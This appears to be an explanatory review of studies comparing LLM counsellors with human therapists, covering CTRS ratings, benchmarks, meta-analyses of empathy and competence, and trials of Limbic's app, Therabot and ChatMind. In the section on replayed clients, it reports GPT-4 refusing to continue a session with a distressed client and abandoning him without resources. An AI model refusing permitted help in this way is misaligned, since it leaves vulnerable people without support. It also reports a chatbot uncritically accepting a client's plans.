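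### A psychiatrist and ChatGPT with the same patient

Sebastian Acevedo and colleagues directly compared a psychiatrist experienced in CBT with ChatGPT-3.5, in a study described in Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025). Each counselled the same role-playing patient for 45 minutes. The psychiatrist used Zoom's chat function, without sound or video, so both sessions took place in text. Although the patient was acted, the person playing the part could respond to what each counsellor wrote.

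Seventy-five mental health professionals and trainees then rated the transcripts on the CTRS without knowing that AI was involved. The experienced psychiatrist was rated very skilful by 43% of them, and ChatGPT by 16%. ChatGPT was more likely to ask too few questions or fail to follow them up. Only 36% of the raters thought the psychiatrist had understood the patient's internal reality, and 19% thought ChatGPT had.

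Some raters commented that the therapist sounded like an AI program, so the blinding was imperfect. The study also used ChatGPT-3.5, which dates from 2022. As in Lamm's study, many raters judged very little material, here from one psychiatrist and one patient.

More than half of the raters thought the psychiatrist had set an agenda that addressed the patient's main problems, compared with 28% for ChatGPT. Weak structure is probably the easier fault to correct. Herbener and colleagues' chatbot had a second model to keep it on course, and Dolan quotes Herbener as saying that such chatbots show promise in following a CBT protocol. The students' chatbot still had trouble with guided discovery.

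### Replaying 27 clients

Iftikhar and colleagues found that human counsellors were better at the therapeutic relationship and the language model was better at CBT method, which looks like the opposite of Herbener's result. The humans were volunteers on Cheeseburger Therapy, an online text service that gives laypeople 25 to 40 hours of training. The language model was GPT-4, with a prompt based on the service's training manual. Seven of the service's counsellors had spent 18 months refining prompts, partly by discussing their own problems with the models in 110 sessions.

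The 27 human sessions had real clients, who agreed afterwards to make the sessions public. Iftikhar and colleagues thought it too risky to give an untested model to vulnerable people, so they fed GPT-4 the client's messages from each transcript and recorded its replies. Three licensed clinical psychologists then rated all 54 sessions without being told which ones used GPT-4.

The psychologists found that the volunteers built trust by making small talk and talking about their own lives, asked open questions, and picked up on hints. One client, who was having panic attacks, also mentioned a child and his own cultural values. The human counsellor asked him whether the child was a recent arrival and what his culture expected of a father, and adapted the CBT to his answers. GPT-4 did not ask about any of this.

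The volunteers also neglected the agenda, tried to work on too many thoughts at once and wandered off the subject. GPT-4 set a clear agenda, explained CBT concepts and quickly chose a thought to work on, though often a superficial one. It also lectured clients and imposed solutions. One psychologist compared how closely it followed the manual to painting by numbers, which is how counsellors begin before they learn to work more freely.

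### What a replayed client can't answer

Replaying a transcript works well enough when the model asks roughly what the human counsellor asked. When GPT-4 asked how a thought about a new job made the client feel, the researchers supplied the answer already in the transcript, that he felt worried and stressed.

Reusing the client's replies from a human counsellor's session works less well when the two counsellors respond differently. One client said that the training for a job would take three years longer than expected. The human counsellor wrote "Oh wow... 3 years??", and the client explained that these came on top of four years already planned. GPT-4 didn't follow up on the remark, so Iftikhar and colleagues left the explanation out of its session. That is fair to both counsellors. But if GPT-4 had asked what the client was afraid of losing in those years, which might have been the better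 question, the transcript would have contained no answer.

A model can therefore miss a discovery that the human made, but it can't make one of its own. The same problem affects warmth and collaboration. The replayed client's messages were all written to someone else, so he can't respond to what GPT-4 says. A real client might have opened up after a sympathetic reply, or corrected a wrong guess and given GPT-4 a chance to recover.

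The replay favours GPT-4 in some ways, because the model receives thoughts and feelings that the human counsellor had to draw out, and the client never complains about a lecture or leaves. It may also make other faults look worse than they would in a live session. When one distressed client mentioned depression, GPT-4 refused to continue and repeated the refusal in response to the messages that followed. The first refusal was a real failure, and the psychologists criticised it for abandoning the client without offering any resources. The repetition may be partly due to the replay, since a live client might have protested or left.

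Iftikhar and colleagues don't report the psychologists' CTRS scores because clients would have responded differently to GPT-4. They argue that a rater can still judge the counsellor's side of collaboration, for example by checking whether it asked what the client thought would help. A rater can reasonably judge whether the counsellor asked, but not what it would have done with the answer.

The results on relational skills conflict with those of Herbener and colleagues partly because their students could respond to the chatbot's warmth, which a replay doesn't allow. The prompts also differed, since the volunteers deliberately gave GPT-4 no persona, whereas the students' chatbot began each session by establishing a connection. The human sessions may also have been better than usual, because clients who liked their counsellor were probably more willing to make the conversation public.

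The findings on technique conflict less than they seem to. Herbener and colleagues compared their chatbot with practitioners who had taken part in studies of CBT competence, whereas GPT-4 was compared with volunteers who had at most 40 hours of training. GPT-4 did better than the volunteers mainly at keeping to the method: setting an agenda, explaining and staying on topic. The psychologists preferred the volunteers on guided discovery and found that GPT-4 had trouble recognising which thoughts mattered most. Herbener and colleagues' raters found the same two weaknesses in live sessions.

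### Writing the therapist's next line

For *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Bedi, Bucur and colleagues (2026) transcribed 17 CBT role-plays from the YouTube channels of licensed professionals. The clients in these recordings were also actors. Five small models each read the conversation up to a given point and wrote only the therapist's next line.

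GPT-4o scored the results on six CTRS items, using the method from CounselingEval, and no clinician rated them. A separate scale from 0 to 2 measured how far each reply probed the client's feelings. The table shows the three models with the highest scores for guided discovery.

| | Human therapists | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (0–6) | 3.88 | 3.29 | 3.29 | 3.53 |
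| Interpersonal effectiveness (0–6) | 4.35 | 3.76 | 3.65 | 3.76 |
| Collaboration (0–6) | 3.18 | 2.24 | 2.82 | 2.24 |
| Guided discovery (0–6) | 3.41 | 3.06 | 3.88 | 3.88 |
| Focus on key thoughts (0–6) | 3.53 | 2.47 | 3.06 | 2.71 |
| Strategy for change (0–6) | 3.29 | 2.12 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| Probing of feelings (0–2) | 0.91 | 1.94 | 0.78 | 0.41 |

The therapists scored higher than every model on every CTRS item except guided discovery, where Mistral and Qwen beat them. That exception contradicts the human raters in the two previous studies and is probably a fault of the scoring. Mistral and Qwen probed feelings less than the other models did, while GPT-4o-mini probed in nearly every reply and still scored lower than the therapists. Guided discovery also depends on following up the client's answers, and in this study the client was always answering the human therapist.

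In one printed example, a client who had eaten nothing all day mentioned worrying about an exam. The therapist asked whether she had been anxious about it and whether anything else was worrying her. GPT-4o-mini said that exams are stressful and asked how she usually managed the worry and what strategies might help. Both asked questions, but only the therapist allowed for a cause other than the exam.

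The therapists' scores are a useful check on the benchmarks. Under the same judging method, these licensed professionals, who were demonstrating their work, scored much lower on interpersonal effectiveness than CAMEL had with simulated clients. Transcribed speech is messier than written text, which may have lowered the therapists' scores somewhat.

Bedi and colleagues also tried giving the models advice from 26 tutorials on CBT. For each reply, a search picked out the three most relevant passages and added them to the prompt. Scores for four of the five models fell on all six items, and only GPT-4o-mini improved on some of them. The advice may not have caused the drop, because with the tutorials the models saw only the last three turns of the conversation instead of the whole session, which could also have lowered their scores.

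### Following the protocol without judging the answers

In the last of these studies, all the clients were artificial, but clinicians rated complete sessions on a scale made for human therapists. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that delivers behavioural activation, a treatment in which depressed people plan worthwhile activities and notice how these affect their mood. GPT-4o ran the chatbot and simulated the 48 clients, aged 14 to 29.

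Two licensed psychotherapists and eight advanced trainees rated 14 parts of the treatment from 0 to 6, where 3 counts as satisfactory. The average was 4.03, and 13 of the 14 parts scored above 3. The chatbot did best at assessing mood (5.42) and planning activities (4.98). It did worst at explaining positive reinforcement (2.92) and at encouraging clients to monitor how activities affected their mood (3.02). Each session had one main rater. Another therapist rated 18 of the sessions again, and the two ratings differed by 0.68 points on average.

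The clinicians' main complaint was that the chatbot accepted whatever the client proposed. One client suggested an evening nap as an activity, and the chatbot put it in the plan without checking whether it was a good idea. A nap at that hour could easily make sleep worse for someone who already lies awake at night. A counsellor who asked about the client's sleep first would follow the same protocol more competently.

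The chatbot went through all seven phases of the treatment in every session, but this finding relied on markers the chatbot itself put in the text. In one of the two worst sessions, the client asked for general advice on motivation and social skills. In the other, the client kept asking, "What if that doesn't help?" The chatbot answered each question as it came and struggled to get back to the plan. Real clients often have such doubts, and a counsellor could have explored what this client expected to go wrong.

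The artificial clients were also easy to work with. The clinicians rated them 2.75 out of 6 for authenticity and 1.23 for difficulty. One clinician said that patients usually start by saying they can't think of any activities, whereas these clients suggested some. Kuhlmeier and colleagues acknowledge that this cooperation may have raised the scores, especially for skills that depend on adapting to the client.

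They propose adding more rules to the prompt. For example, if a client chooses food as a reward, the chatbot should also help find an alternative. Rules like this would probably raise its scores, but each one covers a mistake that somebody has already noticed. Early on, the team had tried giving the chatbot more freedom, but it followed the protocol less closely, so they made it go through the phases in a fixed order.

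The safety ratings show how little a transcript reveals about what a counsellor failed to find out. The clinicians gave the chatbot's messages 5.90 out of 6 for safety, their highest rating. Yet the profiles of the severely depressed clients included suicidal thoughts. In one example profile, Kira, a 29-year-old who has lost her job as a paralegal, sometimes thinks about ending her life. None of the 48 clients explicitly mentioned such thoughts during a session, so the chatbot never had to use its crisis instructions.

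## Which therapist scores go with improvement in human therapy

Clinicians' ratings of a session can't show whether higher-rated sessions help clients more. Researchers have studied this question in human therapy for decades. They score a therapist's empathy or competence, measure the client's symptoms when treatment ends, and calculate the correlation (*r*) between the two. An *r* of 1 means improvement rises exactly in step with the score, and 0 means the two are unrelated. Benchmarks for LLM counsellors use many of the same scales, so these correlations are a rough guide to which benchmark scores deserve attention.

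### What the averages say

Meta-analyses combine the results of many such studies. *Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) combined 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found an average correlation of 0.28 between empathy and outcome. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) found the same average correlation between the therapeutic alliance and outcome in 295 samples with about 30,000 clients.

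Technique seemed to matter much less. Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010) found average correlations with outcome of only 0.02 for adherence and 0.07 for competence, neither statistically significant. Power, Noble and colleagues (2022) updated that work with 62 studies in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*. In conventional study designs, adherence still had no significant link to outcome, but competence had a small, significant one (0.17).

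| Score | Meta-analysis | *r* | Share of variation (*r*²) | People needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Elliott and colleagues | 0.28 | 7.8% | 98 |
| Alliance | Flückiger and colleagues | 0.28 | 7.8% | 98 |
| Competence | Power and colleagues | 0.17 | 2.9% | about 270 |
| Competence | Webb and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.5% | about 1,600 |
| Adherence | Power and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.4% | about 2,200 |
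| Adherence | Webb and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.04% | about 19,600 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in clients' improvement that goes with the score. For empathy this is about 8%. The rest goes with other things, such as how ill the client was and what happened in his life during therapy. If both measures follow a bell curve, a client whose therapist is in the upper half for empathy has a 59% chance of being in the upper half for improvement. With a correlation of 0.07, the chance is 52%, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

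The last column shows how many people a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation with a two-sided test at the 5% level:

*n* ≈ (2.8 / *z*)² + 3, where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% test, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. When *r* is 0.28, *z* is 0.288 and the study needs 98 people, but when *r* is 0.07, *z* is 0.070 and it needs about 1,600. A study with 65 people, the number in Herbener and colleagues' live sessions, would have only about a 62% chance of detecting the empathy correlation of 0.28 and would almost certainly miss one of 0.07.

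### Who gave the score

Clients' ratings may predict outcome slightly better than observers' ratings. Clients rated the alliance in 223 of the samples that Flückiger and colleagues analysed, observers in 66 and therapists in 40. After statistical adjustment, the correlations with outcome were 0.25 for clients' ratings and 0.22 for each of the other two. In an earlier meta-analysis, *Empathy* by Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), empathy ratings correlated with outcome at 0.32 for clients, 0.25 for observers and 0.20 for therapists, but the difference between clients and observers was not significant.

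Some of that small advantage may arise because clients often also report their own improvement, and someone who is pleased with his therapy may score both the therapist and his recovery generously. An LLM judge is an observer, so its scores are better compared with the correlations of 0.22 and 0.25 than with the higher ones for clients. Even that comparison may overrate the LLM judge, since observers of human therapy typically hear the therapist's voice.

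Therapists can also show empathy by knowing what the client thinks. To measure this, researchers ask the therapist to fill in a questionnaire as the client would, and compare the answers with the client's own. This "empathic accuracy" had a correlation of only 0.08 with outcome in the 2011 analysis, and in 2018 it again predicted outcome less well than the other measures. The 2011 figure comes from just five results, and the questionnaires cover what clients can report about themselves, so it is little evidence about core beliefs. Still, it is a reason for caution about tests like MindVoyager, which give credit when the right belief emerges, because understanding the client correctly may not help him unless the therapist does something useful with that understanding.

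Benchmarks compare counsellors, but most of these correlations are based on differences between clients. A client who reports a strong alliance may get on with everybody and would have recovered with any therapist. Comparisons between therapists are therefore more relevant. *Psychotherapy Works*, a later overview, reports that therapists who build better alliances on average also get somewhat better results. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden* cites a meta-analysis in which these differences in alliance between therapists mattered more than differences between patients of the same therapist. These findings support using alliance to compare counsellors, but only when they work with real clients.

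### Why competence predicts so little

The correlation between competence and improvement is low on average but higher in some groups of samples. Power and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 in 13 samples of CBT, 0.37 in four samples of cognitive therapy and 0.34 in five samples of people with anxiety disorders. Flückiger and colleagues found an adjusted correlation of 0.20 between alliance and improvement in CBT. In CBT, which most benchmarks imitate, competence may therefore predict improvement about as well as alliance does.

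However, the average correlation was close to zero in stricter analyses. Some therapists get better results than others for reasons unrelated to technique. In seven samples, researchers accounted for this by modelling which therapist treated which client, and the average correlation was 0.03. In four samples where researchers controlled for alliance, it was −0.01, perhaps because competence helps mainly by strengthening the alliance, or perhaps because of the halo effect. But both groups of studies are small and have wide confidence intervals (−0.15 to 0.21 and −0.36 to 0.35), so neither result rules out a correlation of 0.17.

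Individual studies disagree too. Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024) examined CBT outside clinical trials in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*. They found no support for the idea that more technique or competence would improve results, according to ConsultantLive's *Study finds no link between therapist CBT skill and patient outcomes*. Branson and colleagues (2015), as summarised in *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation*, found that improvement did not rise steadily with competence, but the most competent tenth of their therapists had better outcomes and the least competent tenth had the worst. If that pattern holds generally, a competence score might help identify very poor counsellors but not rank the rest.

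One reason for weak correlations is that the therapists in these studies are too alike. Clinical trials train and supervise their therapists and monitor their sessions, which leaves few very bad therapists to compare with the good ones. Another reason is that raters often disagree. *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* points out that patients also influence how a therapist behaves, so raters need several sessions to judge competence reliably.

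These two problems can shrink a correlation considerably. Suppose the true correlation between competence and improvement among all therapists were 0.30. If competence varied only half as much among the therapists in a trial as among therapists in general, the correlation would fall to about 0.16. A rater reliability of 0.59, the lower of the two figures that Goldberg and colleagues cite for the CTRS, would reduce it further, to 0.16 × √0.59, or about 0.12. A low observed correlation is therefore compatible with competence mattering either a fair amount or little.

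Timing can distort the figures in either direction. A client who has improved by the fifth session is easier to work with, which may make the therapist look more skilful and the correlation too high. When a study scored competence several times, Power and colleagues used the score closest to the end of treatment, which leaves the most room for this effect. Alliance shows the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.22 when researchers measured it early and 0.30 when they measured it late. In the first seven sessions, at least, alliance and symptoms seem to influence each other. But a good therapist may also work hardest with clients who are not improving, which would make the correlation too low.

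### Reflections, questions and difficult clients

None of these averages isolates exploration. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* suggests that an empathy score can't substitute for a separate measure of exploration. The study used a language model to score therapists' behaviour in 1,573 real sessions. Interpreting, reflecting and reacting to the client's feelings tended to go together, and the researchers combined them into a scale of general empathy. Exploration, meaning direct inquiry and probing, formed a separate factor. The study examined what clients disclosed and which emotions they expressed next, but not whether they got better.

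How often a therapist uses a technique does not predict much about how well therapy goes. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) combined 43 samples, totalling 2,710 clients, and found a correlation of about 0.02 between how often therapists used empathic reflections and how well therapy went. It made no difference whether researchers measured the client's next remark, the whole session or the result of treatment. Complex reflections did no better than simple ones. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, a broader review of therapists' statements, found both positive and negative correlations with symptoms.

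The 2023 analysis includes an example that may explain why counts of reflections were not linked to improvement. A therapist guesses what lies behind a client's feelings of failure. The client is silent, sighs deeply, waits almost nine seconds and says "no". A coder would count that guess as a reflection, just as if the client had welcomed it. Counts of LLM counsellors' reflections have the same weakness, so a developer who trains a model to reflect more often has little reason to expect clients to benefit.

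Socratic questioning has better support. The therapist asks questions that lead patients to examine their own thinking, much as the CTRS item on guided discovery requires. Braun, Strunk and colleagues (2015) had observers rate it in the first three sessions of cognitive therapy with 55 depressed patients. When a therapist used one standard deviation more of it than usual with a given patient, that patient's score on a 63-point depression questionnaire was about 1.5 points lower at the next session. Because the study compared sessions with the same patient, the link can't be explained by articulate patients getting more questions and also recovering faster. The link also held after the researchers controlled for changes in the alliance.

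This is only one small study, and a patient who arrives in a more reflective mood might prompt more questions and be about to improve anyway. But the study concerns the skill that Herbener's chatbot lacked and that Huang and colleagues left out of their training reward.

In the Facilitative Interpersonal Skills task, developed by Anderson and colleagues, therapists watch short recordings of difficult clients, such as one who is hostile or withdrawn, and reply aloud as if they were in the room. Observers rate the replies for qualities such as empathy, warmth, persuasiveness and the ability to repair a strained relationship. In a 2009 study of 25 therapists and 1,141 clients, therapists who scored higher had clients who improved more, but therapists' own reports of their social skills did not predict client improvement. In a 2016 study, trainees' scores predicted their clients' outcomes more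 than a year later, mainly in short treatments.

Therapists' responses to fixed clips help predict how their clients do, even though nobody adapts the clips to the therapists' answers. This is encouraging for simple LLM tests that grade single replies, because the format is similar. Unlike most LLM benchmarks, the task uses moments that strain the relationship, where a pleasant manner is harder to keep up, and it has been checked against client outcomes. Researchers could give the same clips to an LLM counsellor. But the task works for people because someone who stays warm and clear with a hostile stranger on a screen probably does so with clients too. A model trained on similar clips could learn to answer them well without becoming any better at a tenth session with a client.

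### Empathy from a machine

These averages could be read as support for the benchmarks, because empathy and alliance predict improvement at least as well as competence does, and LLM counsellors tend to do best on general skills such as empathy. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* combined four studies and found that replies involving AI scored 1.02 standard deviations higher for empathy than doctors' own. If empathy's correlation of 0.28 with improvement were entirely causal and applied to machines, that gain would improve outcomes by about 0.29 standard deviations (1.02 × 0.28). This would be a small effect by the usual conventions, but worthwhile for a service that costs little and is always available.

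Some of the 0.28 correlation probably reflects clients who were already improving and thought better of their therapists as a result. The correlation also comes from therapists who range from cold to warm. If all the leading models are near the warm end, making one of them slightly warmer may not help clients.

Clients may also respond differently to a machine's empathy. Part of the benefit of being understood may come from knowing that another person made the effort, and could have disapproved but didn't. Someone who knows that a chatbot is equally sympathetic to everybody might rate its replies as very empathetic and still get less from them than from a person's. Empathy scores from blinded raters, like those in CounselBench, can't show whether this happens. Other clients may benefit from not talking to a person. Some in Love's survey wanted to be sure that the therapist wouldn't overreact,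 and they may find it easier to trust a machine not to.

Alliance also predicts improvement in internet-based therapy. In 23 samples, Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.275 between alliance and outcome, almost the same as in face-to-face therapy. But many internet treatments have a human therapist. *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* reviews treatments that rely more on software and finds mixed results. In one study, patients who reported a better alliance after three weeks of an internet programme improved more, even after accounting for how much they had already improved. They were also receiving their usual care, so it is hard to credit the programme alone. In another study, alliance at six weeks predicted outcome in ordinary therapy but not in therapy combined with technology.

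Even if a machine's empathy works as well as a person's, an LLM judge may not be measuring it. Elliott and colleagues noted in their 2011 analysis that different measures of empathy generally correlate weakly, and that observers' ratings of recordings agree only moderately with what clients perceive. A judge that rewards sympathetic phrases may be measuring something closer to the number of reflections, which had a correlation of 0.02 with results, than to the understanding that clients and trained observers rate. Researchers could test this by having real clients and an LLM judge rate the same chatbot sessions, then checking whose ratings better predict the clients' symptoms some weeks later.

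## Whether people get better: trials and deployed services

Limbic, a London company that makes a CBT app, examined both session ratings and users' recovery. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, March 2026) describes an experiment with 227 people and an analysis of 8,920 users of the company's app. Both concern the Limbic Layer, software that sits between the user and an ordinary language model. It searches the user's messages for clinically relevant information, uses it to adjust the model's instructions, and checks the model's replies.

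### Clinicians saw a gap that clients did not

In the experiment, participants had a live session with a plain model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same model with the layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts on the CTRS without knowing who or what had conducted each session. The models with the layer scored 43% higher than the plain ones. They also scored higher than the therapists on everything the clinicians assessed, including guided discovery, which Herbener and colleagues' chatbot had handled poorly.

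The AI's margin over the therapists seems very large. According to Limbic's press release on Business Wire, 74.3% of the AI sessions scored above the cutoff for the top 10% of human sessions. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the average AI session scored about 1.9 standard deviations above the average human one. Herbener and colleagues' chatbot scored about 0.3 standard deviations below the human average in its study. Limbic's layer may be very good, but the human therapists may also have done worse than usual. The study covered only text-based CBT, as Emora Health's *AI outperformed therapists what parents should know* points out, and therapists who are used to talking may be less skilful when typing.

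The participants' own ratings did not differ significantly between the layered models and the therapists. Someone who has never had CBT may not notice that a question was well chosen, so the clinicians could have seen a real difference that the participants missed. Or the clinicians may have rewarded textbook CBT that made little difference to the person receiving it. Research on human therapy gives some reason to take the participants' ratings seriously, since clients' ratings of the alliance predict improvement at least as well as observers' ratings do. The experiment compared sessions and did not track recovery, so it can't show whose ratings better predict improvement.

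### Recovery among the app's users

To study recovery, Rollwage and colleagues analysed 19,674 transcripts from everyday use of the app. Some users were members of the public in North America. Others were patients of NHS Talking Therapies, a British public therapy service, who used the app alongside sessions with a human therapist. Over about ten weeks, 51.7% of the users with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with less.

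Nobody assigned users to high or low exposure to the layer. Users increased their exposure by choosing structured therapy sessions, where the layer is most active. It does little during open conversation. Users who choose structured sessions may differ from those who don't in ways that affect recovery. In the invented example below, 60% of motivated users and 25% of the others recover, and the layer has no effect.

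| | High exposure (100 users) | Lower exposure (100 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated users | 75 | 25 |
| Other users | 25 | 75 |
| Motivated users who recover | 45 | 15 |
| Other users who recover | about 6 | about 19 |
| **Total who recover** | **about 51** | **about 34** |

These totals are close to Limbic's figures, even though the layer had no effect. Recovery could also increase exposure, because people who are sleeping better have more energy for exercises, while people who are getting worse may delete the app. Among the NHS patients, those who attended every appointment with their therapist probably did more in the app too, so the therapist could have caused their recovery. Researchers can adjust for things they have measured, such as how severe symptoms were at the start, but motivation is much harder to measure.

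The newsletter Therapist Brief called the study "Promising, Not Proven" and pointed out that its lead affiliations are with the company that built the system. The best reason for caution, though, comes from a randomised trial that Limbic ran itself.

### The same company's randomised trial

McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, randomly assigned 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression to six weeks with either Limbic's app or a digital workbook. The app uses the same kind of layer as the one in the *Nature Medicine* study. The workbook presented the same CBT lessons and exercises in static text and pictures, with boxes to fill in. Neither group had a human therapist. The trial measured anxiety with the GAD-7 (scored from 0 to 21) and depression with the PHQ-9 (scored from 0 to 27).

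| Average over six weeks | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Fall in anxiety (GAD-7) | 2.46 | 3.13 |
| Fall in depression (PHQ-9) | 2.67 | 2.68 |

App users spent nearly four times as long on the material as workbook users but improved no more. Anxiety fell slightly more in the workbook group, but that group started about a point higher and had more room to fall, so the difference isn't evidence that workbooks are better. A further analysis found that the results were about six times as likely if the app and the workbook were equally effective as if they weren't.

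App users found the app easier to use and much more personal than workbook users found the workbook. They also felt somewhat more motivated to use it. A benchmark that graded these qualities would have scored the app well above the workbook. But the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction or in how useful they found the material, and those ratings matched the symptom results more closely.

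To decide how many people the trial needed, McFadyen and colleagues had looked at 240 NHS patients in CBT. The change in anxiety differed by 0.8 points between the 147 who had chosen to log in to the app and the 93 who never had. The trial, which assigned the app at random, was large enough to detect a benefit of about that size but found none. The two groups of patients aren't fully comparable, because the NHS patients also had human therapists and the app may work better as a supplement. Still, the trial didn't reproduce the difference Limbic had already seen between users and non-users, which makes the 52% and 33% less persuasive.

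People who spent more time on their material improved faster in both groups, including the workbook group, whose material had no language model or reasoning layer. McFadyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the CBT material helped, and it may have. But it also shows that greater use can be linked to faster recovery without any AI.

The trial also includes a comparison closer to the exposure analysis. Some participants used the app's "guided sessions", which rely heavily on the layer. In these sessions, the chatbot explores a problem through questions and then recommends an exercise. Within the app group, people who did more guided sessions improved more in anxiety, but not in depression. McFadyen and colleagues then compared 94 people who had used guided sessions with 90 who had made a reasonable effort with the workbook. Anxiety, depression and sleep problems fell at similar rates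 in the two groups. The guided-session users improved more only on a scale of how well they managed at work, at home and with other people. Most of the apparent advantage therefore disappeared when the comparison group had also made an effort.

However, the trial was a weak test of counselling. Participants used the chatbot for about ten minutes a week for six weeks. They came from a website that pays people to take part in research, were not in therapy, and may not have wanted it. The result could be different for people who seek help and talk to a chatbot for an hour every week.

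### Therabot

The best-known trial of an LLM counsellor had much better results. It tested Therabot, a text chatbot from Dartmouth College, and Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes it as the first trial of a generative therapy chatbot. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts, while the rest went on a waiting list.

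In the Therabot group, symptoms fell by about 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorders, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). These figures measure change from the start of the trial. Some participants would have improved anyway, because people tend to sign up for help when they feel worst. Comparing them with people on a waiting list accounts for this, and the Therabot group still improved much more. *Development, system design, safety, and performance metrics of a conversational agent* (the MHAI study) puts the effects at 0.63 to 0.90 standard deviations.

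Comparing Therabot with a waiting list can't show which part of the treatment helped. The Therabot group knew they were getting a new treatment, received a prompt every day and had clinicians monitoring them. The others knew they were getting nothing yet, and some may have put off dealing with their problems until their turn came. If the man who missed work got a message every morning asking how he slept and what he planned to do that day, he might start getting up on time because of the message, even if the chatbot's replies to him were poor. To test whether the counselling itself helped, a trial would have to give the comparison group similar attention from something that doesn't counsel, or that counsels less well.

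The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research, lists three explanations that the trial paper suggests: the content came from established therapies, people could use it at any time, and generative AI made the dialogue natural and personal. All three are plausible, but everyone in the Therabot group got all three, so their effects can't be separated. A comparison with a scripted chatbot that was also available at any time would have tested whether generative AI mattered.

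Users also rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as people rate their alliance with human therapists. But high average alliance and high average improvement in the same group don't show that the alliance caused the improvement. To support that conclusion, the users with the strongest alliance would have to improve most, and preferably their alliance would have been strong before they began to feel better.

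A critic in MindSite News' *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased* objects to judging therapy by symptoms at the end of a study. The critic argues that people also want to get to the root of their problems, understand themselves and improve their relationships, and that these gains take time. This matters especially for exploration, because a client who learns that he sees every setback as proof that he is out of control may score no better on a depression scale four weeks later. But trials could measure such gains directly, for example by asking about relationships a year later, and an LLM counsellor shouldn't get credit for them without that evidence.

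### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

If skill at a particular therapy matters, a chatbot built to deliver it should help people more than a general assistant. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 147 adults over three weeks. One group used ChatMind, an app for solution-focused therapy, which asks what the person wants and helps them find a small step towards it. Another talked to ordinary ChatGPT, mostly GPT-4o, about whatever was bothering them. A third only filled in questionnaires.

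On the PHQ-9, ChatMind users improved by 0.47 standard deviations more than the group without a chatbot, and ChatGPT users by 0.44. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. The second scale puts more weight on how much depression interferes with life, so the benefit may have been narrow. Alternatively, the PHQ-9 result may have been partly luck.

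With 44 people using ChatMind and 60 using ChatGPT, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations between them, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. It would probably not detect a moderate advantage for a specialised chatbot. Of the people using ChatMind, 39% completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of those using ChatGPT. Session grades don't measure dropout, although an app can't help people who have stopped using it.

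A low exploration score can't by itself show that a counsellor fails to help, though exploration may still be useful. ChatMind uses solution-focused therapy, which moves quickly from the problem to the next step, so it would probably do badly in MindVoyager, where the counsellor has to bring out a hidden belief. Yet its users felt less depressed than people who got nothing.

### What the trials show together

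Several reviews from 2026 pool the results of many trials. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 20 randomised trials of generative AI, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. SmarterArticles summarises a larger review by Sohn and colleagues of 39 chatbot trials. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers only CBT, and *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* covers university students and is not limited to LLMs. The table gives effects in standard deviations, and a positive number means that the chatbot group ended with fewer symptoms.

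| What the review pooled | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, 20 trials | 0.21 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Chatbots, 39 trials | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CBT chatbots, 10 trials for depression and 8 for anxiety | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Students, chatbot against little or nothing | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Students, chatbot against another conversational program | −0.17 (not significant) | No reliable effect |

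An effect of 0.21 is small. It means that a randomly chosen person from the chatbot group would have about a 56% chance of having fewer symptoms than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group. When the reviewers used a more cautious method, the plausible range was −0.04 to 0.46, so the effect could be zero.

In the student review, chatbots did clearly better than little or no help, but not better than another program that people could talk to. The second result comes from only two comparisons, both involving a chatbot called MYLO, and is so uncertain that there could be a large effect in either direction. However, McFadyen and colleagues also found no advantage over an active alternative, as did Kuta and colleagues.

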